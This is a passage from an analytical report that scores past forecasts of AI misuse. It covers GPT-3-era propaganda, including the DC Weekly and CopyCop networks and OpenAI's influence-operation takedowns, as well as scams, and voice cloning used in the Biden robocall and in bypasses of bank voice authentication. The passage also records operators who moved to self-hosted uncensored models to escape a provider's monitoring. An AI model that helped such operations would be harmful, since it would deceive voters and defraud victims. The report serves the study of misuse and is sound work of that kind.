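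Most of their predictions follow from cost. If a model writes the text, propaganda becomes cheaper, so more people can afford it, firms that sell it gain an advantage, and each campaign can grow. They also expected text quality to matter. A propagandist who writes a foreign language badly could produce fluent messages, and a campaign that words every post differently would be harder to detect than one that repeats the same text. They thought propagandists might also avoid the control of a company like OpenAI by fine-tuning a smaller model of their own.

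Goldstein and colleagues had "high confidence" only in the general claim that language models would be useful for influence operations. That claim is easy to satisfy, since a tool can be useful to propagandists without changing what anyone believes. They also listed several unknowns, including when easy-to-use text generators would become available to the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, weeks before their report came out.

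### Pills and racist role-play

By March 2022 OpenAI had run its service for 21 months, and it reported that misuse often came "in different forms than we feared most". It had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than political disinformation. It said it had underestimated some kinds of misuse, such as spam promoting dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

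OpenAI had listed spam as a possible misuse in 2019 and again at the launch in 2020, but it misjudged how much of the misuse would be spam rather than political content. This part of the finding seems fairly solid, because OpenAI's tools had screened for political content from the start and should have caught it more reliably than advertisements for pills. But OpenAI did not break down the hundreds of cases by type. A government agency would also hide more carefully than a spammer, and the application review may have deterred propagandists.

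In a pilot study, OpenAI let some customers generate longer texts and found that the length cap had hardly any effect on how often people broke its rules. It came to think that short posts, which make misleading content look popular, could be the greater risk. This is plausible because people are more inclined to believe a claim they have seen several times, as *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* explains, and a language model can reword one claim for many accounts so that it no longer looks copied.

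### A Russian website switches to GPT-3

The best before-and-after evidence on machine-written propaganda comes from DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and listed fake reporters. In December 2023 the BBC and researchers at Clemson University revealed that it belonged to a Russian influence operation. Most of its articles were filler, which made the site look real enough to carry invented stories about Ukraine. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated its false claim that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts.

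Until 20 September 2023 the operators copied their filler almost word for word, mostly from the partisan American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. They then began using a language model to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media, the third task on CSET's list. Some articles appeared with the model's notes still attached, such as a statement that the text took a cynical tone about NATO, as requested. One note named the model as GPT-3, but language models often get their own version wrong, so the site may have used a successor.

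In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) compared 22,889 of the site's articles from the months before and after the switch, all collected before the site was exposed. The operators had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues used the busier period before that as their baseline. Daily output after the switch rose to 2.4 times that baseline.

They also concluded that the site covered a wider range of topics. Software estimated how much of each article dealt with each of 28 topics, and they calculated the entropy of those shares, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of topic i. Entropy is 0 for an article on a single topic and highest for an even mixture. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, but it measures how mixed each article was, and a site could cover many subjects with single-topic articles. The longer list of sources the operators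 used after the switch is better evidence of a wider range.

To test persuasion, Wack and colleagues showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, chosen at random from ten published before the switch and ten published after it. Respondents rated how much they agreed with the article's main claim and how credible the website seemed. Both sets of articles made people more likely to agree with the claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Respondents found the website equally credible with either set.

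So the operators got more text without losing quality, which supports the forecast of larger campaigns. It does not support the forecast of more persuasive campaigns, but it isn't a fair test of that forecast. Goldstein and colleagues expected models to improve on the prose of foreigners who write English badly, whereas DC Weekly had been copying articles by professional writers. *Generative propaganda* also has no comparison site, and the operators may have changed other things in September 2023, such as their staffing. The extra output was mainly filler, so 2.4 times as many articles does not mean 2.4 times as many lies or readers.

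### How far the operations got

Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on influence operations whose accounts it banned. It grades many of these operations on the Breakout Scale, published by the think tank Brookings, which runs from 1 (lowest impact) to 6 (highest). A Category 2 operation reaches few real people. A Category 3 operation is active on several platforms and shows some signs of a real audience, and a Category 4 operation gets into mainstream media.

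The first five operations received low scores, none above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). By October 2024, OpenAI had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks, including hacking groups. It placed every one that had touched on that year's elections in Category 2. The case that attracted the most social media attention, among those described in OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), was a hoax about somebody using AI.

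The exception that month was a Russian operation called "Stop News", which OpenAI put in Category 3. In February 2025, OpenAI gave a Category 4 rating to the Chinese campaign described in its *Operation "Sponsored Discontent"* (2025).

| Report | Operation | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel | 2 or lower |
| October 2024 | Four networks with some election content | 2 |
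| October 2024 | "Stop News", Russia | 3 |
| February 2025 | "Sponsored Discontent", China: anti-American articles in Latin American news sites | 4 |
| February 2026 | "Trolling Stone", several countries: defence of an alleged cult leader under arrest in Argentina | Low 4 |
| February 2026 | "No Bell", Russia: articles in African news sites | Low 4 |
| August 2026 | A supposed think tank with operators in Russia | Low 3 |
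| October 2026 | "Bogus Bylines", Iran: articles by invented journalists | 4 (2 for its comments) |
| October 2026 | "Dark Clark", Russia: a front organisation in Latin America | 5 |

Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, presents the two October 2026 cases as the first high-impact campaigns OpenAI has reported. However, OpenAI had given a 4, the same grade as the Iranian case, as early as February 2025.

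The scale behind the table's apparent steady rise gives much more credit for where a text appears than for how many people read it. In the "Sponsored Discontent" case, at least one newspaper had labelled an article as sponsored, so the operators had probably paid for some of their placements. The Facebook posts in "Trolling Stone" typically drew fewer than ten reactions, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), and the operation received a 4 because regional news sites in Argentina ran some of its articles. "Stop News" received a 3 largely because it appeared to have partnerships with other outlets. OpenAI later found that the main X account of the operation's Africa-focused brand had 172 followers.

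The supposed think tank in the August 2026 case was the International Burke Institute, which listed Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 of its articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts promoting the site. The institute disputed press coverage of the findings, according to CFR's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*.

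A high grade also doesn't measure how much of the work AI did, as "Dark Clark" shows. Its Russian operators, by their own account, wrote to schools in Lima in May 2026 from an email address that imitated the regional education authority's. They asked the schools to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. At least one school did so. A Polish news site picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by proposing an entry ban on Bandera's admirers. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI considers this its widest-reaching case because a politician responded.

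The trick needed a fake email address and some knowledge of Polish history. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for fake audio recordings, and one recording, about water cuts in La Paz, led the Bolivian government to issue a denial. But they mainly used it to write reports for their superiors, and OpenAI warned that the operators sometimes claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI mostly did not see them using its models to create campaign material.

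### Is writing or distribution the bottleneck?

Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, argued in 2024 that AI helps propagandists produce more text and translate it, but doesn't help with their main problem of getting it in front of people in a credible way. "If you don't have the distribution systems", he told NPR, "you're going to struggle".

OpenAI later reported that in one Russian operation, some machine-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. The same model wrote them all, so the text is unlikely to explain the difference. OpenAI attributed it mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them. Russia's Doppelganger campaign also experimented with AI, and CyberScoop reported that Meta, Facebook's owner, had not seen real users do much to spread the campaign's fake news outlets.

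The Iranian case complicates the argument because the operators used ChatGPT to get past editors, and good writing helps an article get distributed when an editor decides what gets published. They polished long English articles about the war between the United States and Iran, wrote accompanying pitches, and sent both out under seven invented names. About a dozen small and medium-sized outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles. One outlet had almost two million Facebook followers (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). Darren Linvill of Clemson University, one of the researchers who studied DC Weekly, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have found this much harder a few years earlier.

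The same operators also generated batches of social media comments, which hardly anyone noticed. Across the 30 influence operations it has exposed, OpenAI finds that those that get material into real media outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. This suggests that OpenAI's original worry about long articles was better founded than the worry about short posts that replaced it in 2022, even though the length cap was a poor response to the original worry.

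Nimmo's assessment may miss the most successful covert operations, because those go undetected. OpenAI can report only on operators who used its models and were caught, and clumsy operators are presumably easier to catch. The Iranian articles began to appear in July 2025, more than a year before OpenAI exposed the operation. The reported cases therefore can't show how many operations exist, and their low grades may understate what the best ones achieve.

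The reply is more convincing for quiet operations than for bulk propaganda. A few good articles under a false name can go unnoticed for years, but filling social media with machine-written posts takes thousands of accounts, which the platforms already try to detect. People would also have noticed if automated text had drowned out ordinary conversation there. So distribution is probably the main limit on bulk propaganda, but OpenAI's reports are weak evidence about quiet operations.

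### Operators who went elsewhere

Gated access let OpenAI see what these operators were doing, and in several cases this exposed much more than their use of ChatGPT. Linvill said that using AI as a shortcut had helped get the Russians in "Dark Clark" caught. This runs against the prediction that language models would make propaganda harder to discover. Rewording removed the copied phrases that investigators had searched for, but operators who used a company's service also left the company a record of their prompts.

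OpenAI can record misuse only while operators use its service. A user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later returned to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's models. Those reports described a much larger effort with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the group's own computers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had already found that operators increasingly combined several companies' models.

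The successors of DC Weekly also switched to a model they could run themselves, so OpenAI could not ban them from using it. After the BBC exposed the site, similar ones appeared under the names of invented newspapers in other American cities, and analysts call the wider network CopyCop. By September 2025 it had more than 300 fake news sites and was generating their articles on its own machines with uncensored versions of Llama 3, Meta's open-weights model, according to the OECD's *AI-Powered Russian Disinformation Network Expands with Hundreds of Fake News Sites* (2025).

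Since 2024, any propagandist with modest computing power has been able to run a model better than GPT-3 with no company watching. Some have done so, and at least one network, CopyCop, grew large with such a model. But nothing like the flood of propaganda in the more alarming forecasts has come to light, so OpenAI's gate is unlikely to be the main reason that no such flood came earlier.

Set against this evidence, the predictions of Goldstein and colleagues did fairly well on production and less well on effects.

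| Prediction | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| More, and more varied, propagandists | Cannot tell: detected cases don't show the total |
| Firms for hire become more important | Partly: firms or suspected firms in Israel, Pakistan and Iran, with no earlier count to compare |
| Campaigns grow | Yes, at DC Weekly |
| Existing methods become cheaper | Probably: operators saved work on translation, editing and internal reports, though their costs are unknown |
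| New tactics, such as one-to-one chatbots | Partly: the clearest case is a romance scam |
| Text becomes more persuasive | Partly: no gain at DC Weekly, but better English for the Iranians |
| Propaganda becomes harder to discover | Partly: less copied text, but prompts that gave operators away |

### Spam, scams and phishing

Spammers already had lists of addresses and cheap ways to reach them, and they had little to write because one message can go to millions of people. A language model therefore adds little to the crudest spam beyond varying the wording to get past filters. It should add more to fraud that depends on long conversations, especially in a language the fraudster does not speak.

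OpenAI's cases fit that expectation. In February 2026 the company described a network, very likely in Cambodia, that advertised a fake dating agency to Indonesian men who liked golf and yachts. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist answered the men who clicked on the advertisement and sent them to Telegram. There, people used ChatGPT to translate and write messages that pressed each man to pay for a series of "missions". The scammers' records suggest they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify either figure.

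A second Cambodian group targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. It invented at least six law firms that promised to recover the losses for a fee. The group used ChatGPT most often for translation, sometimes asking for replies in American English or in the style of a lawyer. The FBI publicly warned about the scheme.

The reports also describe phishing, with less sign that it succeeded. In 2024 a suspected Chinese hacking group sent OpenAI employees emails with a malicious attachment, and the company's filters blocked the ones sent to work addresses. The group had also asked ChatGPT which subjects would interest government employees and what to name an attachment so that it would get through. OpenAI judged that the hackers could have found the same information in public sources. A year later it banned a group of Chinese-language accounts that had asked for help with phishing.

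OpenAI has also said that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the company can count only the scams it recognises, and because a scammer can send one generated message to thousands of people, while checking a suspicious text protects only the person who received it.

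None of this measures how much fraud language models have added. Bans show that scammers use the models, but estimating the effect takes other evidence, such as trials that send machine-written and human-written phishing messages to similar people and count who clicks. The share of spam written by machines is less useful, because it rises when spammers replace their templates with a language model, even if they send no more messages and fool no more people.

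### The five questions

The propaganda column gives the score for the forecast made by both CSET and Goldstein and colleagues, and the spam column gives the score for OpenAI's June 2020 list. Both columns count time from GPT-3's announcement in May 2020.

| Question | Propaganda | Spam and scams |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Yes | Yes |
| Actor | Yes: groups linked to Russia and China, and firms for hire | Cannot tell: OpenAI named none |
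| Timing | Partly: the first well-documented case began in September 2023 | Partly: by March 2022, possibly within the first year |
| Magnitude | Partly: much more text in some campaigns, but little sign of more influence | Cannot tell: OpenAI gave no figure |
| Link to GPT-3 | Partly: mostly later models, and perhaps GPT-3 itself at DC Weekly | Yes: GPT-3 itself, through OpenAI's own service |

The link to spam was confirmed for GPT-3 but not for GPT-2. OpenAI could confirm it because the spammers were its own customers, whereas anyone who sent spam with a downloaded copy of GPT-2 left no such trace. Some of the difference between the two models' records of misuse may therefore exist because OpenAI could see how people used GPT-3.

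## Voice cloning: held back by large companies, sold by small ones

Voice-cloning software uses a recording of a person to turn typed text into speech in that person's voice. Adobe, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI each demonstrated such a system between 2016 and 2024 but kept it from the public. While OpenAI controlled GPT-3, spammers had few other sources of text of that quality. But people who wanted to clone a voice could use ElevenLabs, a start-up that had opened its tool to anyone 14 months before OpenAI announced that it was withholding its own.

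### The systems that stayed in the lab

Adobe showed a program called VoCo in November 2016. According to The Register's *What's that, Adobe?* (2016), it needed about 20 minutes of someone's speech, and Adobe described it as a research project. An Adobe employee told a user on the company's forum that Adobe had no plans yet to put it in any product (Herman, 2016). Inverse warned that someone could rearrange a politician's speech into a tirade, and reported that Adobe was working on an audio watermark to prevent such misuse.

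Adobe does not appear to have released VoCo since, or to have cited danger as the reason. Software companies often abandon prototypes, so VoCo is a doubtful example of withholding.

Microsoft's researchers were more explicit about the risks when they presented VALL-E in January 2023. It could copy a voice from three seconds of speech, and they warned that people might use it to fool voice-identification systems or impersonate a particular speaker. They published a paper and sample recordings but not the model. They repeated the warning in June 2024 with VALL-E 2, which they said matched human recordings on two standard tests. Meta presented Voicebox in June 2023 and said it could copy a voice from two seconds of audio. It withheld the model because of "potential risks of misuse" but gave few details about them.

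OpenAI announced Voice Engine on 29 March 2024. Its *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) said that imitating people's voices carried serious risks, "especially top of mind in an election year". OpenAI gave a small group of partners access on condition that they got each speaker's consent and told listeners that the voice was artificial. Jeff Harris of OpenAI's product staff told TechCrunch that the company first wanted to understand where the technology was dangerous, and it set no release date.

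OpenAI had already been using Voice Engine in public for six months. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explains that the model had produced ChatGPT's spoken replies since September 2023, in voices based on hired actors. OpenAI withheld only the ability to copy anyone's voice.

| System | Speech needed | Misuse the developer named | Status in December 2026 |
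|---|---|---|---|
| VoCo (Adobe, 2016) | 20 minutes | Passing off altered speech as real | No known release |
| VALL-E (Microsoft, January 2023) | 3 seconds | Fooling voice identification, impersonation | No known release |
| Voicebox (Meta, June 2023) | 2 seconds | Unspecified | No known release |
| Voice Engine (OpenAI, March 2024) | 15 seconds | Impersonation, especially before elections; fooling bank voice checks | Not public under that name; a similar service for approved customers |
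| VALL-E 2 (Microsoft, June 2024) | 3 seconds | As for VALL-E | No known release |

The similar service is called Custom Voices. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access in December 2025, but still only for "eligible customers". OpenAI asks those customers for two recordings, one of the speaker reading a fixed consent sentence and one for the model to copy, and checks that the voices match. OpenAI's guide does not mention Voice Engine, so Custom Voices may run on a newer model. Microsoft has also sold voice cloning to approved businesses since late 2023. So at least two of the four companies eventually offered voice cloning, though not to the general public.

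### How a few seconds can be enough

VoCo built its model of a voice from the speaker's own recordings, so it needed enough speech to cover the sounds of the language. The newer systems learn how people speak in general before they receive a sample of the voice they will copy. Microsoft trained VALL-E on about 60,000 hours of English speech from thousands of readers. A model trained on this much speech learns how the same sentence sounds with different pitches, accents and speaking styles. It then needs the short sample only to determine which of these many possible voices to use.

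VALL-E clones a voice much as GPT-2 continues a text. Software converts speech into a sequence of codes, each representing a tiny slice of sound. The model takes the codes for three seconds of someone talking, along with the text of a new sentence, and predicts the codes that would follow if the same person read that sentence. Other software then turns the predicted codes back into audio. Voice Engine instead uses diffusion, which starts with random noise and removes a little at a time until the result resembles the person in the sample reading the new text. Neither system needs further training for a new voice, which makes cloning fast and cheap.

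The drop from 20 minutes of audio to a few seconds mainly affects private people, who may have left only a voicemail greeting or a short video on social media. It hardly matters for public figures, because anyone can find hours of their speech online.

### ElevenLabs, and trouble within a week

ElevenLabs, a British start-up founded by former Google and Palantir employees, opened a test version of its software to the public on 23 January 2023, according to Gizmodo. PC Gamer's *AI company promises changes* reports that users could clone a voice by uploading a one-minute clip and then have it read up to 2,500 characters of text.

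Six days later, users of the anonymous forum 4chan were posting cloned celebrity voices. Vice found imitations of the podcast host Joe Rogan and the actress Emma Watson, among others, saying racist and otherwise abusive things. In the best-known clip, a clone of Watson's voice read from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. Other clips were closer to disinformation. In one, an imitation of President Biden announced that he was sending troops to Ukraine. In another, which Fortune (2023) described, an imitation of Bill Gates said that the COVID-19 vaccine causes AIDS.

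In a tweet that the AI Incident Database quotes, ElevenLabs described a "crazy weekend" and admitted that it was seeing increasing misuse. The company soon limited voice cloning to paying customers.

Microsoft's warning about impersonation came true less than four weeks after publication, though through another company's product. The people responsible were pranksters and harassers, whom Microsoft had not mentioned, and many of the clips were too absurd to deceive anyone for long. Watson and the others were victims of abuse, but this was a different harm from losing savings to a cloned voice.

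Fraudsters may have used cloned voices well before ElevenLabs existed. In March 2019 the head of a British energy company sent €220,000 to a fraudster after a phone call from someone who sounded like his German boss. The company's insurer, Euler Hermes, attributed the voice to AI software, though a good human mimic could also have produced it.

### The robocall came before the warning

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had written the script and included "malarkey", one of Biden's favourite words.

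The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), a decision by the US telephone regulator, reconstructs the operation from emails, payment records and an interview with Kramer. An acquaintance made the recording with ElevenLabs' software for $150. The acquaintance, a magician from New Orleans, told NBC News that the job took less than 20 minutes and cost him $1. A calling company then placed 9,581 calls in one evening. They displayed the phone number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who was urging people to vote for Biden.

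The FCC fined Kramer $6 million. Lingo Telecom, which had carried nearly 4,000 of the calls, paid $1 million to settle its own case, according to In Compliance Magazine's *FCC Reaches Settlement with Transmitter of Spoofed Election Calls* (2024). But a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of all 22 criminal charges in June 2025. His lawyers had argued that Biden was not a declared candidate and that the recording never named him, according to Ramer's *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025).

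Three voters and the League of Women Voters also sued Kramer. He did not appear in court, and in November 2025 a federal judge ordered him to pay the voters $7,500 each and banned him from doing anything similar nationwide. He told Insurance Journal (2025) that he would not pay, and he has also refused to pay the FCC's fine.

Kramer testified that he had meant to alert people to the dangers of AI. Weiss undid his Medicaid comment experiment, but Kramer's calls went to real voters with nothing to show they were fake, so they count as harm whatever his motive.

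OpenAI announced Voice Engine in March 2024, about ten weeks after these calls, so its public warning about an election year described something that had already happened with a competitor's product. OpenAI may have expected this, since it had been showing the technology to policymakers and discussing the risks with them since the summer of 2023. But what it told them then is not public, and the March 2024 warning deserves little credit as a prediction.

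The clone also added less harm than the publicity suggests. A human impressionist could have read the same script, and the calls reached voters through a commercial calling service and a false caller ID, both much older than voice cloning. Cloning saved Kramer from having to find an impressionist and let him go from script to recording in a morning. Laptop Mag's *ChatGPT maker's new AI is so good that you can't be trusted* responded to Voice Engine by warning of "major disruptions" if people believed cloned voices of politicians. The robocall had not visibly disrupted the result, as Biden won the primary even though voters had to write in his name.

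### Can people and banks tell?

Predictions of widespread fraud depend partly on whether cloned voices are convincing, and experiments suggest that they are. In a 2023 study by Kimberly Mai and colleagues at University College London, 529 people listened to real and machine-made speech and recognised the machine-made recordings 73% of the time. In a 2025 study with more recent software, Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, found that listeners identified artificial voices as artificial only about 60% of the time. When listeners heard a clone and the original, they took them for the same person about 80% of the time.

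In both studies, participants heard strangers' voices and knew they were being tested. A mother knows her son's voice much better than a stranger's, but a scammer can call on a bad line, make the son seem to be crying, and tell her to hurry. The experiments can't show whether her familiarity with the voice outweighs these tactics. Asking a simple question can help even when the listener can't tell that a voice is fake. In July 2024 someone who sounded like Ferrari's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, called another executive at the company. The caller hung up when the executive asked which book Vigna had recently recommended to him.

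Some banks let customers identify themselves by voice. Their software compares the caller's speech with a stored recording, often of a set phrase. In February 2023, a month after ElevenLabs opened to the public, the journalist Joseph Cox used its service to clone his voice and get into his own account at Lloyds Bank. He also had to enter his date of birth. In 2024, Shari Vahl of the BBC got past the voice checks at Santander and Halifax with a clone of her own voice.

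Journalists tend to publish the attempts that work, so a systematic test is more informative. In 2023, Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo attacked several voice-authentication systems, including their defences against artificial speech. They got in within six tries up to 99% of the time. Against a commercial system from Amazon, a single four-second attack worked about 10% of the time. Even that rate is too high for a system that protects bank accounts, because criminals can try many accounts.

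These results support OpenAI's advice, given when it announced Voice Engine, that banks should phase out voice authentication. But the advice came 13 months after Cox had shown the problem. In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference he was terrified that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint for large transfers.

Evidence that criminals have stolen much money this way is harder to find. The FBI's statistics have no category for it, and a bank that refunds a customer may never publish the case. Criminals can also more easily pretend to be the bank and get the customer to give them the password. The FBI counted about 4,700 complaints about account takeovers in 2025, with losses of $359.7 million, and has warned that criminals pose as a bank's support staff to carry them out.

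### What the fraud figures count

The most useful figures come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports from victims. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) includes a count of AI-related complaints, which the FBI did not track in 2023 or 2024. The FBI received 22,364 of these complaints, with losses of $893 million, out of about a million complaints and $20.9 billion in total losses.

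| Type of fraud, 2025 | All reported losses | Losses in AI-related complaints | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Tech and customer support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
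| All types, including others | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

Business email compromise means tricking a company into sending money, typically by posing as its boss or a supplier. Despite the name, it can involve phone calls.

A complaint counts as AI-related if it mentions artificial intelligence. This includes complaints about chatbots, fake photographs and forged video as well as voices. It also seems to include investment scams that merely advertised an "AI trading system", which might partly explain the high share for investments. So most of the $893 million probably did not involve cloned voices.

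The count also misses many cases, because many victims never report a fraud and people fooled by a cloned voice may never learn that it was one. The FBI notes that investment scams cost more than $8 billion in total, of which only $632 million was in AI-related complaints, and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. That is likely true of some victims, but there would be the same gap if most scammers did not use AI.

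The most common warning is about scammers who clone a relative's voice and call pretending to be in trouble. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to these "distress" scams in 2025. It isn't entirely clear from the FBI's wording whether every case involved a cloned voice, but even if they all did, that would be about 24 cents of every $1,000 in reported losses.

By a rough calculation, cloned voices would be a small part of impersonation fraud even if the count missed most AI-related losses. In the last four types of fraud in the table, before the total, criminals typically pose as a boss, a lover or relative, an official or a support worker. Together these frauds cost $6.9 billion, of which AI-related complaints account for $76 million, or 1.1%. If the true AI-related figure were ten times higher, it would still be only 11%, and some of that would involve chatbots writing emails.

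The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, separately received more than a million reports of impostor scams in 2025, with losses of $3.5 billion, nearly 20% more than in 2024 (FTC 2026). These totals include scams by text message and email as well as by phone, and do not show how many scammers used a cloned voice. The FTC's total for reported losses to all fraud rose faster, by about 25%, to a record $16 billion. If voice cloning had transformed impostor scams, losses to them would probably have grown at least as fast as losses to other fraud.

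The FTC's explanation for part of the increase also suggests why cloning has had a limited effect. Reports about fake government officials rose by 40%, partly because of text messages demanding payment for road tolls. A scammer can send the same text to thousands of people without knowing anything about them. A cloned distress call requires a recording of someone's voice and the name and phone number of a relative, and a person usually has to handle the conversation. As software improves, it can automate more of this work, so cloning may come to have a larger effect.

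### Larger numbers from people who sell protection

Much higher estimates appear in the press, often from companies that sell defences against voice fraud. In 2023 the security firm McAfee surveyed about 7,000 people in seven countries and reported that one in four had experienced an AI voice scam or knew someone who had. Most of these people were describing someone else's experience, and several people can know the same victim. In the same survey, 70% doubted they could tell a cloned voice from a real one. If they were right, they couldn't reliably report how many cloned voices they had heard.

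Vendors also like to quote a 2024 forecast by the consulting firm Deloitte that generative AI could help push US fraud losses to $40 billion by 2027. That figure includes fraud that doesn't involve AI, though some articles present it as a forecast of losses to AI fraud alone. Deloitte's starting figure for 2023 was $12.3 billion, which can't be a count of AI fraud because the FBI recorded $12.5 billion in losses that year from internet crime of every kind.

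Vendors have useful knowledge. Pindrop, which sells software for detecting fake voices, identified ElevenLabs' software as the source of the Biden recording. One of its executives said in Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) that the pace of such scams and the believability of the voices had "fundamentally changed". He was describing attacks that his company sees directly. But Pindrop's customers are organisations worried enough to pay for protection, and a company that sells protection has no reason to correct an estimate that is too high.

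### Altman's fraud crisis

Altman also told the conference in July 2025 that he feared a significant "fraud crisis" was coming very soon, because AI had defeated most of the ways people prove who they are. He gave no figure, so the fairest test is whether fraud losses have risen unusually fast since then.

| Year | Losses reported to the FBI | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | – |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | 64% |
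| 2022 | $10.3 billion | 49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | 26% |

The increase in 2025 was large but smaller than in three of the previous four years, and the fastest growth came before ElevenLabs opened to the public. One can reasonably call $20.9 billion a crisis already, but that crisis began without cloned voices. Altman's warning has not come true so far, but he gave it in the middle of 2025 and the FBI has not yet published its figures for 2026, so it is too early to say that he was wrong.

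### Did OpenAI's restraint change anything?

A fraudster who couldn't use Voice Engine in 2024 could use ElevenLabs or one of its competitors. Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products, examined six such services in March 2025 by trying to clone an employee's voice from existing audio. Its report, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, concluded that four of the six did not take basic steps to stop people from cloning a voice without permission. The four, which IT Brew (2025) names as ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, only asked users to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to use the voice.

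The other two services, Descript and Resemble AI, did somewhat better. Descript had users record a consent statement, but Consumer Reports thought users could easily get around this. They could presumably generate the recording with a clone from a service with fewer safeguards, and OpenAI's Custom Voices may have the same weakness.

OpenAI hoped its example would influence others. In March 2024 it proposed that any widely available cloning service should verify that the speaker had agreed, and should refuse to imitate prominent people. ElevenLabs began blocking clones of some politicians' voices in early 2024, but more likely because of the Biden robocall than because of OpenAI. A year after OpenAI's proposal, most of the services that Consumer Reports tested still had no real consent check.

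Even strict checks at all six companies would not have stopped a determined user. The programmer James Betker had published Tortoise, a voice-cloning system with open weights, in 2022. Microsoft released an open-weights speech model called VibeVoice in August 2025, more than two years after it withheld VALL-E. Microsoft removed the code within weeks because people had used the model in ways the company had not intended, but others already had copies.

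The argument for OpenAI's decision is that ChatGPT had far more users than ElevenLabs, so a free cloning button in it would have reached many people who would never have looked for one. That probably matters little for organised fraud, since professional criminals will pay a few dollars for a subscription. It matters more for impulsive abuse, such as the clips that appeared on 4chan or a teenager's attempt to humiliate a classmate, because people are more likely to try it when the tool is free and already on their phone. No one has measured whether withholding the tool reduced this kind of abuse, but that seems more plausible than a reduction in fraud.

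The decision also kept a useful tool from some patients. Doctors at a Rhode Island hospital group used Voice Engine to recreate the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour. They worked from a video she had recorded for a school project, so a system that needed 20 minutes of speech would have been useless to her. Similar patients outside the small group of partners could not use Voice Engine, although they too could turn to companies such as ElevenLabs. Because these substitutes existed, withholding Voice Engine gave people less protection but also deprived patients of less.

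Altman said in July 2025 that voice-cloning technology existed even though OpenAI had chosen not to release it, and that some bad actor would release it. By then, ordinary companies had been selling it for more than two years. On the available evidence, withholding Voice Engine probably prevented some casual abuse but had little effect on fraud.

### The five questions

Adobe and Meta said too little about misuse to be scored. The table covers Microsoft's January 2023 warning about VALL-E and OpenAI's March 2024 warning about Voice Engine.

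| Question | VALL-E | Voice Engine |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Yes: impersonation of particular speakers | Yes: impersonation for fraud and, before the announcement, in an election |
| Actor | Cannot tell: Microsoft named none | Cannot tell: OpenAI named none |
| Timing | Yes: within four weeks | Yes: within a year, though the harm had already begun |
| Magnitude | Cannot tell: no figure, and no count of cloned voices | Cannot tell: "serious risks", with no figure |
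| Link to the withheld model | Partly: comparable products, above all ElevenLabs | Partly: comparable products, above all ElevenLabs |

Both columns have the same answers, but Microsoft's warning was the better forecast because it came before the first widely reported misuse of ElevenLabs. When OpenAI issued its warning, investigators were already examining the robocall. Microsoft also predicted that people would fool voice-identification systems. That happened within weeks, but in the documented cases journalists and researchers did it.

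## DALL·E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion: the forecast of abusive images

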